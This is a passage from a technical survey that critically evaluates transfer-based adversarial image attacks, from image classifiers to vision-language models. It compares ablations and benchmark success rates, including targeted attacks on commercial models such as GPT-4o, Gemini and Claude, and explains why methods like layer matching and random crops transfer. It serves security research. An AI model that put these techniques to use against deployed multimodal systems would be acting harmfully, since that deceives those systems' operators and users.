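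Their theoretical argument compares two networks. The first computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its vector of $H$ features and $w$ holds the output weights. The second uses the features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any pixel change that fools one fools the other. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the hidden features changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

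If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best choice against the first network, the ratio of the two effects averages zero and has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 768 features this is about 0.03. The second network feels roughly 3% of the effect, and half the time in the wrong direction.

For an attack on pixels, the same set-up leads to the opposite conclusion. A rotation preserves distances, so

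$$\lVert Q^{-1}\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-Q^{-1}\phi(x_{\text{tgt}})\rVert_2=\lVert\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi(x_{\text{tgt}})\rVert_2.$$

An image that matches the target at this layer of the surrogate matches it equally well in the victim. The attacker doesn't need to know the rotation, because the same rotation relates the two models' features for both images. The same pixel change therefore has the same effect in both models, but only if the rotation holds for perturbed images as well as natural ones. The two-pixel example shows how this condition can fail.

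Gupta and colleagues tested their distinction on ten ResNet18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. They looked for a single perturbation that would make 20 images of one class look like another class. Pixel perturbations succeeded about as often, or slightly less often, on classifiers the researchers had not attacked. Perturbations added at a hidden layer transferred far worse. Attacking as many as seven classifiers at once did not noticeably help, and perturbations at the earliest hidden layer tested transferred best. The researchers suggest that features have diverged less by that layer, which fits the CKA results.

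They did not test pixel perturbations computed from a hidden-layer loss, the case that matters here. Their measurements are still useful because they show that two models can be almost identical by one measure of similarity and unrelated by another. For pairs of independently developed language models, the average cosine similarity between the two models' features for the same text was below 0.05, about what unrelated vectors would give. CKA for such pairs ranged from around 0.4 to 0.99.

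For an attack on pixels, the most relevant comparison is between gradients. Wang, Ma and colleagues already rank PRAF-Attack's layers by gradient agreement, but only among the surrogates. Several of their victims are open models, so researchers could compute the gradient of a victim's loss after the attack is finished and compare it with each surrogate layer's gradient. If the intermediate layers' gradients agreed with the victim's better than the last layer's does, that would directly support the second premise.

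### Following a perturbation through both models

The closest anyone has come to observing the third and fourth premises is a pair of studies of the Feature Distribution Attack. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues realised that the small networks the attack uses to estimate class probabilities at each layer can also work as measuring instruments. They trained them on the victims' layers too, and defined the disruption at layer $l$ as the rise in the estimated probability of the target class:

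$$\text{disruption}_l=p\big(y_{\text{tgt}}\mid f_l(x_{\text{adv}})\big)-p\big(y_{\text{tgt}}\mid f_l(x)\big).$$

Each layer of each model has its own small network, which estimates the probability that the layer's features belong to a given class. If the estimate for "fire truck" is 2% before the attack and 82% after it, the disruption at that layer is 0.80. Because each layer has its own network, disruption can be compared across models without deciding which layer of a ResNet corresponds to which layer of a DenseNet, and rotations of the feature space don't distort the comparison.

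An ordinary attack on the output strongly disrupted only the last few layers of the surrogate and caused very little disruption anywhere in the victim. Attacks on an early layer disrupted early layers the most, and the effect faded with depth. They still caused many errors, so the change carried through and grew, but not in the direction of the target class. Attacks on the layer that transferred best caused high disruption throughout both models. These results are strong evidence that output attacks rely on something the victim lacks, and fair evidence that attacks on a well-chosen layer do not.

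The results give less support to the idea that a change in the intermediate layers carries through to the output. Perturbations from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 reached a disruption of up to about 80% in some layer of a victim, but the best attacks from these surrogates produced the target class only 34% and 18% of the time, respectively. For VGG-19, the peak disruption was about 40% and the best targeted success rate was 2.3%. The peaks and the success rates may come from different attacks, but the gap between them is large.

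The later multi-layer study by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues measured disruption on 5,000 adversarial examples per attack, transferred between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 in both directions. When they attacked a single intermediate layer, the features in the middle of the surrogate looked like the target class with nearly 100% probability, but disruption dropped sharply in the last few layers of both models. Between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the victim misclassified 90.3% of these examples but assigned only 19.4% to the target class. Adding a loss on the surrogate's output left disruption in the middle about the same and raised it in the last layers. Targeted success rose to 40.3%, while the error rate fell to 84.4%.

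Changing shared features reliably makes the victim model answer wrongly, but making it give the intended answer also requires the output loss. This is consistent with the designs of SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack, which both keep a loss on the final embedding.

However, the output loss helps only when the two models perform similar tasks. When Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues used one 1,000-class model to attack another, adding the output loss raised the five-layer attack's targeted success from 38.6% to 57.9%. They also used a ResNet-50 trained on the usual 1,000 narrow classes to attack a DenseNet-121 trained on 15 broad ones, and there the output loss lowered targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3%. When the tasks differed, the inner layers remained useful but the output did not, as the second premise predicts. Vision-language models may be closer to this mismatched case, because CLIP learned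 to match images with captions and the victim learned to write text.

Adding more inner layers to the attack raised disruption in both the surrogate and the victim, at roughly the expected depths. Adding the second layer, an early one, raised disruption in early layers, and adding the fourth, which was close to the output, raised it in late ones. This does not show that matching several depths favours shared features, because any stronger attack might raise disruption in both models. The gap between the two models is more informative. Disruption in the middle layers was clearly higher in the surrogate than in the victim, even at layers the attack did not target, which suggests that features private to the surrogate still account for part of the change. If matching more layers favours shared features, this gap should narrow as layers are added.

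The measure has a weakness, because the small networks are also classifiers and an adversarial perturbation can cause them to misclassify. In the surrogate, the attack directly raises the estimate of one of these networks, so a reading close to 100% at that layer is expected. The small network may classify those features as the target's even though the later layers would not. The readings in the victim are more reliable because the attacker did not use the victim's small networks.

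Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues also suggest why the best layer is where it is. They propose that a network's features change from task-specific to model-specific, and that the layer with the highest targeted success marks the change. This turning point can't explain the success rate, because they use the success rate to locate it. In a separate measurement, they compared the small networks' estimates for ten classes at each layer with the surrogate's final prediction, and found that agreement began to rise sharply just after the best layer. That is consistent with their account, but features close to the output would predict the output well in any network, whether or not other models shared them.

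### Other explanations for the same gains

Even if models do share features, intermediate matching could improve transfer for other reasons. For example, combining losses from several layers may act like an ensemble. Suppose each of $k$ layers gives a gradient with the same shared part, of length $a$, and a private part of length $b$ that points in an unrelated direction for each layer. When the gradients are summed, the shared parts add up to $ka$, but the private parts add up to only about $\sqrt{k}\,b$. With three layers, the ratio of shared to private grows by a factor of about 1.7, even though no single layer is better than any other. If the private parts are the same in every layer, which is plausible because transformer layers pass most of their input along, the ratio does not improve.

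The earlier example shows the same effect. With ten private features, following the final score moved the victim by 0.32, and matching the layer moved it by 0.30. Giving the two directions equal weight moves it by 0.37, because their private components partly cancel. An experimenter who added the layer loss to the final loss might credit the gain to better features in the layer, even though matching the layer alone did slightly worse than following the final score.

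Averaging cannot fully explain how well the Feature Distribution Attack transfers, since attacking a single layer already gave far better targeted transfer than attacking the output. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues also compared adding layers with adding models, by attacking the outputs of surrogate ensembles of up to five classifiers. In almost every case, attacking the layers of one classifier gave better transfer than attacking the outputs of several. The ensembles improved most when the added classifier came from the same family as the victim model. Against VGG-16, for example, success rose sharply when VGG-19 was added. These results favour the idea that particular shared features matter more than the number of terms averaged, although the two attacks also differed in their loss functions.

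Another possibility is that extra losses steady the gradient from one step to the next. Steadying can matter even in an attack with no intermediate-layer loss, such as Yuan and colleagues' FRA-Attack. Removing its momentum, so that each step used only the current gradient, lowered average success on three commercial models from 60% to 38%. The attack's gradient filter steadies the gradient in another way, without using the surrogate's features. It splits the pixel gradient into waves from coarse to fine and multiplies each by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the coarsest to 1 for the finest. Adding the filter raised average success on the same three models by 2.4 points, but success on Gemini 3 Flash fell from 53.1% to 50.8%.

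Momentum, at least, has a large enough effect that a small improvement in steadiness could be mistaken for an effect of better features, but steadiness does not seem to account for all of PRAF-Attack's gain. Wang, Ma and colleagues keep the early steps of the attack stable by starting with a coarse version of the target, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again. Intermediate-layer matching helped both with and without this coarse start. If both techniques worked only by steadying the gradient, we might expect matching to add little once the coarse start was in place.

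The extra losses might also lead the attack to a flatter optimum, where small changes to the image barely raise the loss. The victim is in some ways like a slightly altered surrogate, so an adversarial example that still works after small alterations is more likely to work on the victim too. Researchers could check this by adding random noise to the adversarial images and measuring how quickly the surrogate's loss rises. However, flat optima and shared features could occur together if perturbations that rely on features only the surrogate uses are more fragile.

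Huang, Katsman and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ILA's loss is easier to optimise, because ILA sometimes beat the original attack even on the surrogate, where transfer plays no part. The first Feature Distribution Attack study provides similar evidence. It measured how well a layer separates classes by comparing how many small steps it takes to move an image's features into the region of another class with how many it takes to move them into the region of their own. DenseNet-121 separated classes best and VGG-19 worst, which is also their order as surrogates. With only three models that could be a coincidence, but a layer that separates classes well gives the attack a clearer target, whether or not the victim shares its features.

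### An experiment to separate them

The most useful experiment would divide a surrogate layer into a shared part and a private part, and match each separately. To find the two parts, researchers could take a large set of images, perturb each one in many ways, and record how the features of the surrogate and a second model change. The shared part would consist of the directions in the surrogate's layer in which changes best predict changes in the second model, and the private part would consist of an equal number of directions that predict them worst. Comparing changes rather than the features themselves avoids the problem in the two-pixel example.

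The researchers would then run four attacks that use the same loss on the final embedding and differ only in the layer loss. One matches the shared part, one the private part, one the same number of randomly chosen directions, and one has no layer loss. The layer losses need the same number of terms, and the researchers should rescale their gradients to the same length so that none has more influence on the steps. The victims should be models that weren't used to make the division, preferably with differently trained encoders. DINOv2 would be a good choice if the surrogate and the second model are both from the CLIP family.

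If shared features explain the gain, matching the shared part should give most of it and matching the private part almost none. Matching the shared part should also make the attack weaker on the surrogate. In the example, changing $s$ alone raised both models' scores by 1.00, which was the largest increase in the table for the victim and the smallest for the surrogate. If averaging explains the gain, all three layer losses should help by similar amounts.

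Researchers need to measure steadiness and flatness in the same runs, because the shared part might also give steadier gradients. The cosine between successive gradients would measure steadiness, and the rise in loss under random noise would measure flatness. Researchers could then adjust the momentum until attacks on the shared and private parts had equally steady gradients, and compare the flatness of the finished images. If attacks on the shared part still transferred better when the gradients were equally steady and the optima equally flat, steadiness and flatness could explain little of the difference.

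## Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have tested feature attacks most thoroughly on image classifiers. Early papers reported large gains from attacking internal layers, but part of those gains came from weak baselines.

### What the early papers reported

Huang, Katsman and colleagues tested ILA mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of about 4/255. They used each of four convolutional classifiers in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as victims. The baseline was twenty steps of an ordinary attack, and ILA replaced the last ten. ILA lowered the victims' accuracy by a further 18 percentage points on average when the ordinary attack was I-FGSM, but by 6 points when it was I-FGSM with momentum. The gain was smaller with momentum because the baseline was stronger, while ILA performed about equally well in both cases.

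Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA with four surrogates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten steps. They reported an average gain of 9.5 points over rival attacks on seven undefended classifiers, all convolutional. The gain varied between model pairs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, FIA succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best rival and 33.1% for a plain momentum attack. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, FIA and the best rival were nearly tied, at 91.5% and 91.2%. In the same experiments, NRDM, which pushes features away from their original values without weighting them, did worse than plain momentum on all six other classifiers when VGG-16 was the surrogate.

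The multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack had the most striking results, and it is the only one of the three that aims for a target class. In transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a momentum attack on the output produced the target class 3.0% of the time. The multi-layer attack by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, which used five inner layers and an output loss, did so 57.9% of the time. Each figure is an average over 75,000 attacks, so chance has almost no effect on it.

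However, the attacks in this comparison took only ten steps, which is very few for a targeted attack on the output. On VGG-16, the momentum attack succeeded 1.5% of the time and the multi-layer attack 43.5%. In the February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an output attack with 300 steps reached 22.8% with the same types of surrogate and victim. The multi-layer attack's true lead may therefore be closer to two to one than to thirty to one, although the images and model versions differed and the multi-layer attack might also have improved with more steps.

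### A common test

That benchmark runs many attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255 and, for most attacks, ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The victims are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended systems. Untargeted attacks take ten steps. Feature attacks use momentum unless they have their own update rule, so the natural baseline is momentum with the ordinary classification loss.

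The benchmark ranks attacks by their average over all thirteen models. This average includes the surrogate, where nearly every attack succeeds, and the five defences, which raise separate questions. The table therefore also gives averages for the undefended models that the attacker did not use.

| Attack | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers | ViT alone | Published average, all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
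| Momentum, ordinary loss | 49.6% | 22.8% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| ILA | 55.6% | 25.1% | 12.8% | 37.7% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% | 12.6% | 38.6% |
| RPA | 82.7% | 52.2% | 35.9% | 59.5% |
| P2FA | 93.2% | 69.5% | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.7% | 71.6% |
| DIM (no feature loss) | 64.8% | 40.5% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| OPS (no feature loss) | 98.7% | 94.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

RPA, P2FA and BFA all build on FIA's idea of weighting features by importance. FIA computes the weights from copies of the image with single pixels blanked out, while RPA blanks out whole patches of various sizes. BFA computes them from images produced partway through an attack on the surrogate, in order to play down features specific to the surrogate and emphasize those that other models might share. P2FA changes the important features directly, several times, and then searches for pixels that would produce the changed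 features.

DIM and OPS belong to a different family of methods, which transform the input. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. OPS combines random transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial image. Both keep the ordinary loss on the output.

ILA and FIA do little better than momentum. Their published averages are within a point of momentum's, although the thirteen results listed for each attack actually average 39.4% for ILA and 41.0% for FIA. NAA, the variant of FIA that adds up gradients along a path, averages 40.5%. The later methods do much better, with BFA averaging nearly twice as high as momentum, but OPS, which uses no feature loss, beats BFA by almost 20 points.

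Wang, Ge and colleagues warn against directly comparing attacks from different families, as the last comparison does, because an attacker can combine them. When Wang, Guo and colleagues added input transformations and another gradient technique to FIA, its success rate when transferring from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 rose from 70.4% to 79.7%. The benchmark shows that an attack can transfer very well without a feature loss, but it does not test combinations, so it cannot show whether adding one would improve OPS.

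The benchmark also fixes the number of steps but not the computation. Plain momentum needs ten gradient computations per image, whereas FIA with its original settings needs forty because it first processes thirty masked copies. Many input-transformation attacks average over several copies at every step. Wang, Ge and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation their attacks use. Until they do, some of the differences between methods may just reflect differences in computation.

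### Convolutional victims and transformers

All the attacks in the table do worse on transformers than on convolutional networks, and worst on ViT. On the convolutional networks VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, FIA beats the momentum attack by 13 and 12 points, and ILA beats it by 11 points on each. On ViT, both do about 2 points worse than the momentum attack. They do somewhat better than it on Visformer, which includes convolutions, and on Swin, which limits attention to small windows and so processes images more locally than ViT does.

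This suggests that the features ILA and FIA disturb in ResNet-50 are shared with other convolutional networks but hardly with ViT. If so, the extent to which intermediate features are shared depends on the pair of models. BFA reached 52.7% on ViT, compared with 14.5% for momentum, so an attack on a convolutional network's features can transfer to a very different architecture. BFA also did better than P2FA on ViT and PiT but worse on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, so the best method for similar victim models may not be the best for dissimilar ones.

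Dissimilarity probably explains only part of the low success rates on ViT. The benchmark also includes attacks computed on ViT, and one of them, FPR, had an average success rate of 73% on the four convolutional networks and 64% on the other three transformers. If differences in architecture were all that mattered, FPR should have done better on the transformers. VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 seem easy to fool with attacks computed on almost any model, while ViT is hard to fool with attacks computed on ResNet-50.

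Adversarial examples made by attacking all four convolutional networks at once with the ordinary loss succeeded against the four transformers 54% of the time. BFA, one of the better feature methods, reached 73.5% using only ResNet-50. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues had earlier found something similar among convolutional networks.

### Is it the weighting?

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that the choice of weights is crucial. Comparing FIA with RPA provides good evidence for this, because the two attacks differ mainly in how they mask the image, and the average rises from 38.6% with FIA to 59.5% with RPA. In a more controlled test in the FIA paper, Wang, Guo and colleagues compared an unweighted loss with one weighted by the gradient at the clean image and one weighted by the average gradient over masked copies. The averaged gradient gave the best transfer in every case they tested.

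But two unweighted attacks also do well in the benchmark. TAP, the oldest method in the group, fooled VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more than 93% of the time, compared with 64% to 72% for ILA and FIA. TAP fooled ViT only about 15% of the time, roughly the same as momentum. It may do well on convolutional networks because it uses many layers, keeps the classification loss or favors smooth perturbations.

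The other exception is LTP, which trains a network to generate perturbations instead of optimising each image separately. Its training loss is just the distance between clean and perturbed features. It averages 75.1% over all thirteen models, more than BFA, and reaches 53.5% on ViT. This is possibly because a generator trained on many images has to find changes that disturb features in general, and so learns less from details specific to any single image. Averaging over masked copies might help FIA's successors in a similar way. On this view, transfer depends on filtering out unreliable directions, and explicit feature weights are one way to do that.

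Using an internal layer is therefore not enough by itself. ILA and FIA both use one but barely beat momentum, while methods that choose the direction of the change more carefully do far better.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted transfer is a harder test and is closer to the goal of intermediate-layer alignment. The benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks. The Logit attack, which raises the surrogate's score for the target class, is a baseline.

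| Attack | On the surrogate | Three convolutional victims | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 57% | 20% | 11% |
| FFT | 97% | 11% | 8% |
| CFM | 99% | 55% | 42% |
| BFA | 25% | 4% | 4% |
| ILPD | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| OPS | 84% | 24% | 23% |
| L2T | 100% | 83% | 74% |

Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) is the method closest to feature alignment. It takes an existing adversarial example and adjusts its features at a middle layer, strengthening those that support the target class and suppressing those of the original class. FFT reached the target class far more often than Logit on the surrogate but less often on the other models. This is the pattern expected from overfitting, even though the attack works on a middle layer.

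BFA and ILPD, two of the better untargeted feature methods, almost never produced the target class. They were not designed to, and rarely did so even on the surrogate. Their results confirm that a high fooling rate is a poor predictor of targeted success. OPS also did much worse in the targeted tests, falling from 96% on the seven undefended victims to 24%. L2T, which chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step, was the strongest attack in these tests.

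Wang, Ge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that manipulating intermediate representations "consistently outperforms" manipulating the output. They cite three attacks, CFM, FFT and Po+Trip, but only CFM transferred better than Logit. Po+Trip averaged about 6% on the seven victims, compared with 15% for Logit, and they describe its loss as working on the output scores. CFM alters internal features by randomly mixing in those of clean images, but it still computes its loss from the output. CFM's success is better evidence for disturbing the surrogate's features during the attack, much as ILPD does, than for matching them to a target.

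Logit is a questionable baseline, though, which makes the comparison with FFT less certain. An attack with full access to a model and 300 steps should almost always reach its target on that model, and several others in the benchmark did. Logit did so only 57% of the time, so its settings may not have suited this version of ResNet-50. Better settings might improve or worsen its transfer.

### Weak baselines

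Wang, Ge and colleagues argue that many papers report progress because they leave strong earlier attacks out of their comparisons. In their clearest example, VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by sampling points around the current image, averages 52.7%, while two later gradient methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, average 36.3% and 39.9%. They also found papers that compared new input transformations only with gradient methods, which are usually weaker. *TransferBench*, a benchmark of attacks that combine several surrogates with a few queries to the victim, similarly criticizes earlier evaluations as "systematically biased", partly because they ignored how the choice of surrogates affects the results.

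The FIA paper's results differ from the benchmark's even though the paper did compare FIA with DIM. FIA beat DIM on every undefended victim with every surrogate in the paper, but in the benchmark the two attacks are level on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, and DIM is well ahead on the other five victims. FIA's advantage over the momentum attack on Inception-v3 was 28 points in the paper, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, but under 3 points in the benchmark, with ResNet-50.

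The choice of layer could explain part of this. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that FIA and NAA are closely tied to the surrogate's architecture, because someone has to choose a layer for each model. For ResNet-50, it places FIA one block later than the original paper did for ResNet-152. A benchmark that runs FIA at a poor layer would underrate it. But an attack this sensitive to the choice of layer is also less useful to someone who cannot test it on the victim model.

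### One surrogate, and mostly disruption

The benchmark's main limitation is that it relies on ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In the FIA experiments, changing the surrogate from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 raised the plain momentum attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from 57.2% to 80.3%, an increase about as large as the gains claimed for many new attacks. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found differences even between closely related surrogates, with ResNet-34 transferring better to VGG-16 than either the smaller ResNet-18 or the larger ResNet-50. The ranking of feature methods might also change with a different surrogate, particularly a transformer. The benchmark includes one attack on ViT's middle-layer features, FDAP, which averages 48.4%, but no momentum baseline on ViT for comparison.

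Most of the feature methods in the benchmark also use a single layer and push features away from those of the clean image. DSVA comes closer to combining whole-image and regional features. It trains a generator to change global features from one self-supervised transformer and local features from another. It succeeded on 90% of examples against the three convolutional victims and 53% against the four transformers, less than LTP against both groups. The benchmark does not test DSVA's global and local parts separately, so it is unclear what each contributes.

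The targeted results do not include the Activation Attack or the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack. The best evidence from classifiers that pulling features at several layers towards a target helps transfer therefore still comes from Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, who used only convolutional networks as surrogates and victims.

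## Evidence from vision-language models

The SGHA-Attack and PRAF-Attack papers both include ablations, in which the researchers add or remove one part of the attack and rerun it. Ablations are better evidence about intermediate layers than comparisons with other attacks, which usually differ in several ways at once.

### Adding inner layers to SGHA-Attack

Wang, Luo and colleagues added different combinations of their own losses to AttackVLM's caption matching, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives targeted success rates for the combinations relevant to layer depth.

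| Losses | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 48.2% | 70.6% | 27.6% |
| Caption, reference images at the last layer | 83.2% | 83.3% | 66.1% |
| Caption, reference images at inner layers | 84.9% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| Caption, reference images at both | 88.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% |

On LLaVA, adding the layer loss to caption matching raises targeted success from 27.6% to 92.9%. Part of that gain comes from the reference images that the layer loss introduces, not from depth. Matching the same images at the last layer alone gives 66.1%. The fairest estimate of what the inner layers add is the difference between the second and fourth rows, which is 30 percentage points on LLaVA, 12 on BLIP-2 and about 6 on UniDiffuser.

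Moving the references from the last layer to the inner layers raised the share of images that fooled LLaVA from 87.7% to 99.9%. Among the images that fooled it, the share that produced the target meaning also rose, from about three quarters to more than nine tenths.

Adding the layer loss also makes the caption matter less, because the layer loss has a much larger weight than the caption loss. This shift alone could help, since matching images transfers better than matching captions, but it can't explain a rate above 90%. AttackVLM's image matching uses no caption loss and reached only 61.0% on LLaVA in the same study.

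### Removing inner layers from PRAF-Attack

Wang, Ma and colleagues removed PRAF-Attack's three components one at a time and tested each version on 100 image pairs per model, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful when the judge's similarity score for the two descriptions was above 0.5.

| Version | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-13B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Average |
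|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 92% | 94% | 69% | 76% | 76% | 81.4% |
| Without the coarse-to-fine target | 88% | 93% | 68% | 70% | 69% | 77.6% |
| Without layer selection | 77% | 90% | 36% | 51% | 60% | 62.8% |
| Without patch filtering | 86% | 90% | 64% | 73% | 68% | 76.2% |

Removing layer selection weakens the attack by far the most, but Wang, Ma and colleagues don't say whether the attack then matched a different set of inner layers or none. It more likely matched none, because their plots compare versions with and without the module, and a related plot includes a setting with no intermediate layers.

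The scores also fit that reading. Without inner layers, PRAF-Attack would be M-Attack with five surrogates and a coarse-to-fine target. On 1,000 pairs, M-Attack with those surrogates succeeded 65.2% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 75.0% on LLaVA-1.6. PRAF-Attack without layer selection scored 77% and 90% on the 100 pairs, but the full attack also scored 5 or 6 points higher on those pairs than on the 1,000. Subtracting that difference leaves a gap of 6 to 10 points, which the coarse-to-fine target could plausibly explain.

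PRAF-Attack matches patches only at the layers it selects, so if the inner layers were removed, every patch term was removed too. The 18.6-point drop would then reflect the loss of both the inner layers and patch matching. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to apply the same patch loss at the last layer, and they report no such test.

Results for IAU-FOA, whose only patch term is at the last layer, suggest how that test might turn out. Jia, Qin and colleagues used the same five surrogates, and IAU-FOA lost 16.3 points on average without that term. On GPT-5.4, IAU-FOA fell from 81% to 55%, and PRAF-Attack from 69% to 36%. The comparison is rough because the victims and image pairs differ, but patches at the last layer may provide much of what PRAF-Attack gains from its inner layers.

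The effect also varies between victim models. It is 33 points on GPT-5.4, far more than chance would produce with 100 pairs, but only 4 on LLaVA-1.6, which could easily be chance. The attack already succeeded 90% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 without the inner layers, so its success rate had little room to rise.

### Did SGHA-Attack have the victim's own encoder?

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack on 1,000 images against each of six open models, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 steps. For three commercial models, they used 100 images and an ensemble of three CLIP encoders, and added their losses to M-Attack. The commercial-model results below are for a limit of 16/255 and 300 steps.

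| Victim | Vision encoder | AttackVLM, image matching | M-Attack | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.1% | 23.1% | 89.4% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 82.8% | 9.9% | 94.7% |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 84.0% | 9.3% | 95.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 81.0% | 7.9% | 95.6% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.0% | 11.1% | 96.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 15.6% | 4.4% | 73.4% |
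| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 0% | 47% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 | undisclosed | 0% | 45% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | undisclosed | 0% | 7% | 26% |

The paper never states which surrogate was used against each open model. The surrogates are the same sizes as the open models' encoders, and the results suggest that the surrogate was often the attacked model's own encoder or a very similar one.

AttackVLM easily beats M-Attack on every open model but rarely succeeds on the commercial ones, where M-Attack does better. The larger budget is not the only reason, because the same reversal appears at 8/255 and 100 steps. With those settings, AttackVLM fooled BLIP-2 on 97.8% of images and M-Attack on 30.8%, while on GPT-4o the rates were 8% and 32%. M-Attack's random crops keep the perturbation from fitting one encoder too closely, which hurts if the victim has the same encoder but helps if it has a different one.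 Commercial services may also resize or crop images before passing them to the model, which would favour M-Attack too, but a shared encoder better explains M-Attack's poor results on the open models.

If the encoders were the same, the results on open models show transfer across projectors and language models, but not across vision encoders. The projectors may also differ less than Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest when they contrast MiniGPT-4's linear projection with InstructBLIP's Q-Former. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes MiniGPT-4 as BLIP-2's architecture, including the Q-Former, with a linear projection added. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 therefore share an encoder and a type of projector, and SGHA-Attack's success on them differs by only one point. Testing on all three adds little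 evidence of transfer beyond testing on one.

However, attacks can fail to transfer even between models that share an encoder. Gu and colleagues attacked whole vision-language models by computing the loss on the language model's text, with "unknown" as the target answer. On BLIP-2 models, a standard version of this attack transferred only about 10% of the time. When they randomly shifted the surrogate's attention between image regions at each step, the rate rose above 70% in the best cases. An attack computed through one language model can thus overfit to that model, even when the victim uses the same image encoder. Attacks on the encoder alone largely avoid this problem, and AttackVLM succeeded more than 80% of the time on these three models without matching features at any intermediate layer.

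### Why LLaVA gains the most

A shared encoder might also explain the large gain on LLaVA. The LLaVA version in this test probably uses patch tokens from the next-to-last layer, as LLaVA-1.5 does, and AttackVLM changes those only indirectly. The deepest layer that SGHA-Attack uses in ViT-L is layer 22 of 24, where it also matches the average patch token. If the surrogate is LLaVA's encoder, this matching loss acts almost directly on the language model's input.

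Adding the inner layers helps UniDiffuser least. This could be because UniDiffuser takes CLIP's final embedding as an input, so matching the final output already targets something it uses directly. A ceiling on success can't explain why UniDiffuser gains less than BLIP-2, since both start at about 83% with last-layer references, and adding the inner layers raises UniDiffuser to 88.8% and BLIP-2 to 95.7%.

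On this account, the layer loss helps because it changes the features that the victim uses, and different encoders need not have any intermediate features in common. Wang, Luo and colleagues could test this by attacking LLaVA with the patch average at layer 22 alone, first from a surrogate with the same encoder and then from one with a different encoder. If layer 22 alone gave most of the gain only with the matching encoder, the gain would have little to do with features that different encoders share.

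LLaVA-NeXT is the most informative of the open victims. Its encoder is a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 for larger images, so a surrogate working at 224 pixels would be similar but not identical. Gu and colleagues found the difference in resolution enough of an obstacle that they tested LLaVA only with other LLaVA models as surrogates. From LLaVA to LLaVA-NeXT, AttackVLM drops from 61.0% to 15.6%, while SGHA-Attack drops from 96.4% to 73.4%. This is decent evidence that SGHA-Attack's additions still help after a modest change of encoder, but it doesn't separate their individual effects.

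The commercial results don't isolate the effect of intermediate-layer alignment. SGHA-Attack beats M-Attack on GPT-4o by 79% to 47%, a gap too large to be chance, but it also uses five reference images and a caption loss that M-Attack lacks. The ablation covers only UniDiffuser, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. Reference images alone made a large difference on those models, so they may account for a good part of the commercial gain too.

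### More varied surrogates or deeper matching?

PRAF-Attack faces a broader set of victims. Wang, Ma and colleagues used 1,000 image pairs for each of six open and six commercial models, at 16/255 with 300 steps. Its main rivals match only the last layer:

- M-Attack takes random crops at each step and matches their features to the target's.
- M-Attack-V2 combines the gradients from several crops to make each step less noisy.
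- MPCAttack combines features from encoders trained in different ways and matches them with a contrastive loss.

| Victim | M-Attack | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.8% | 76.5% | 86.0% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 59.4% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 66.6% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 63.1% | 83.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.9% | 74.0% | 85.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 43.1% | 78.0% | 86.1% |
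| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
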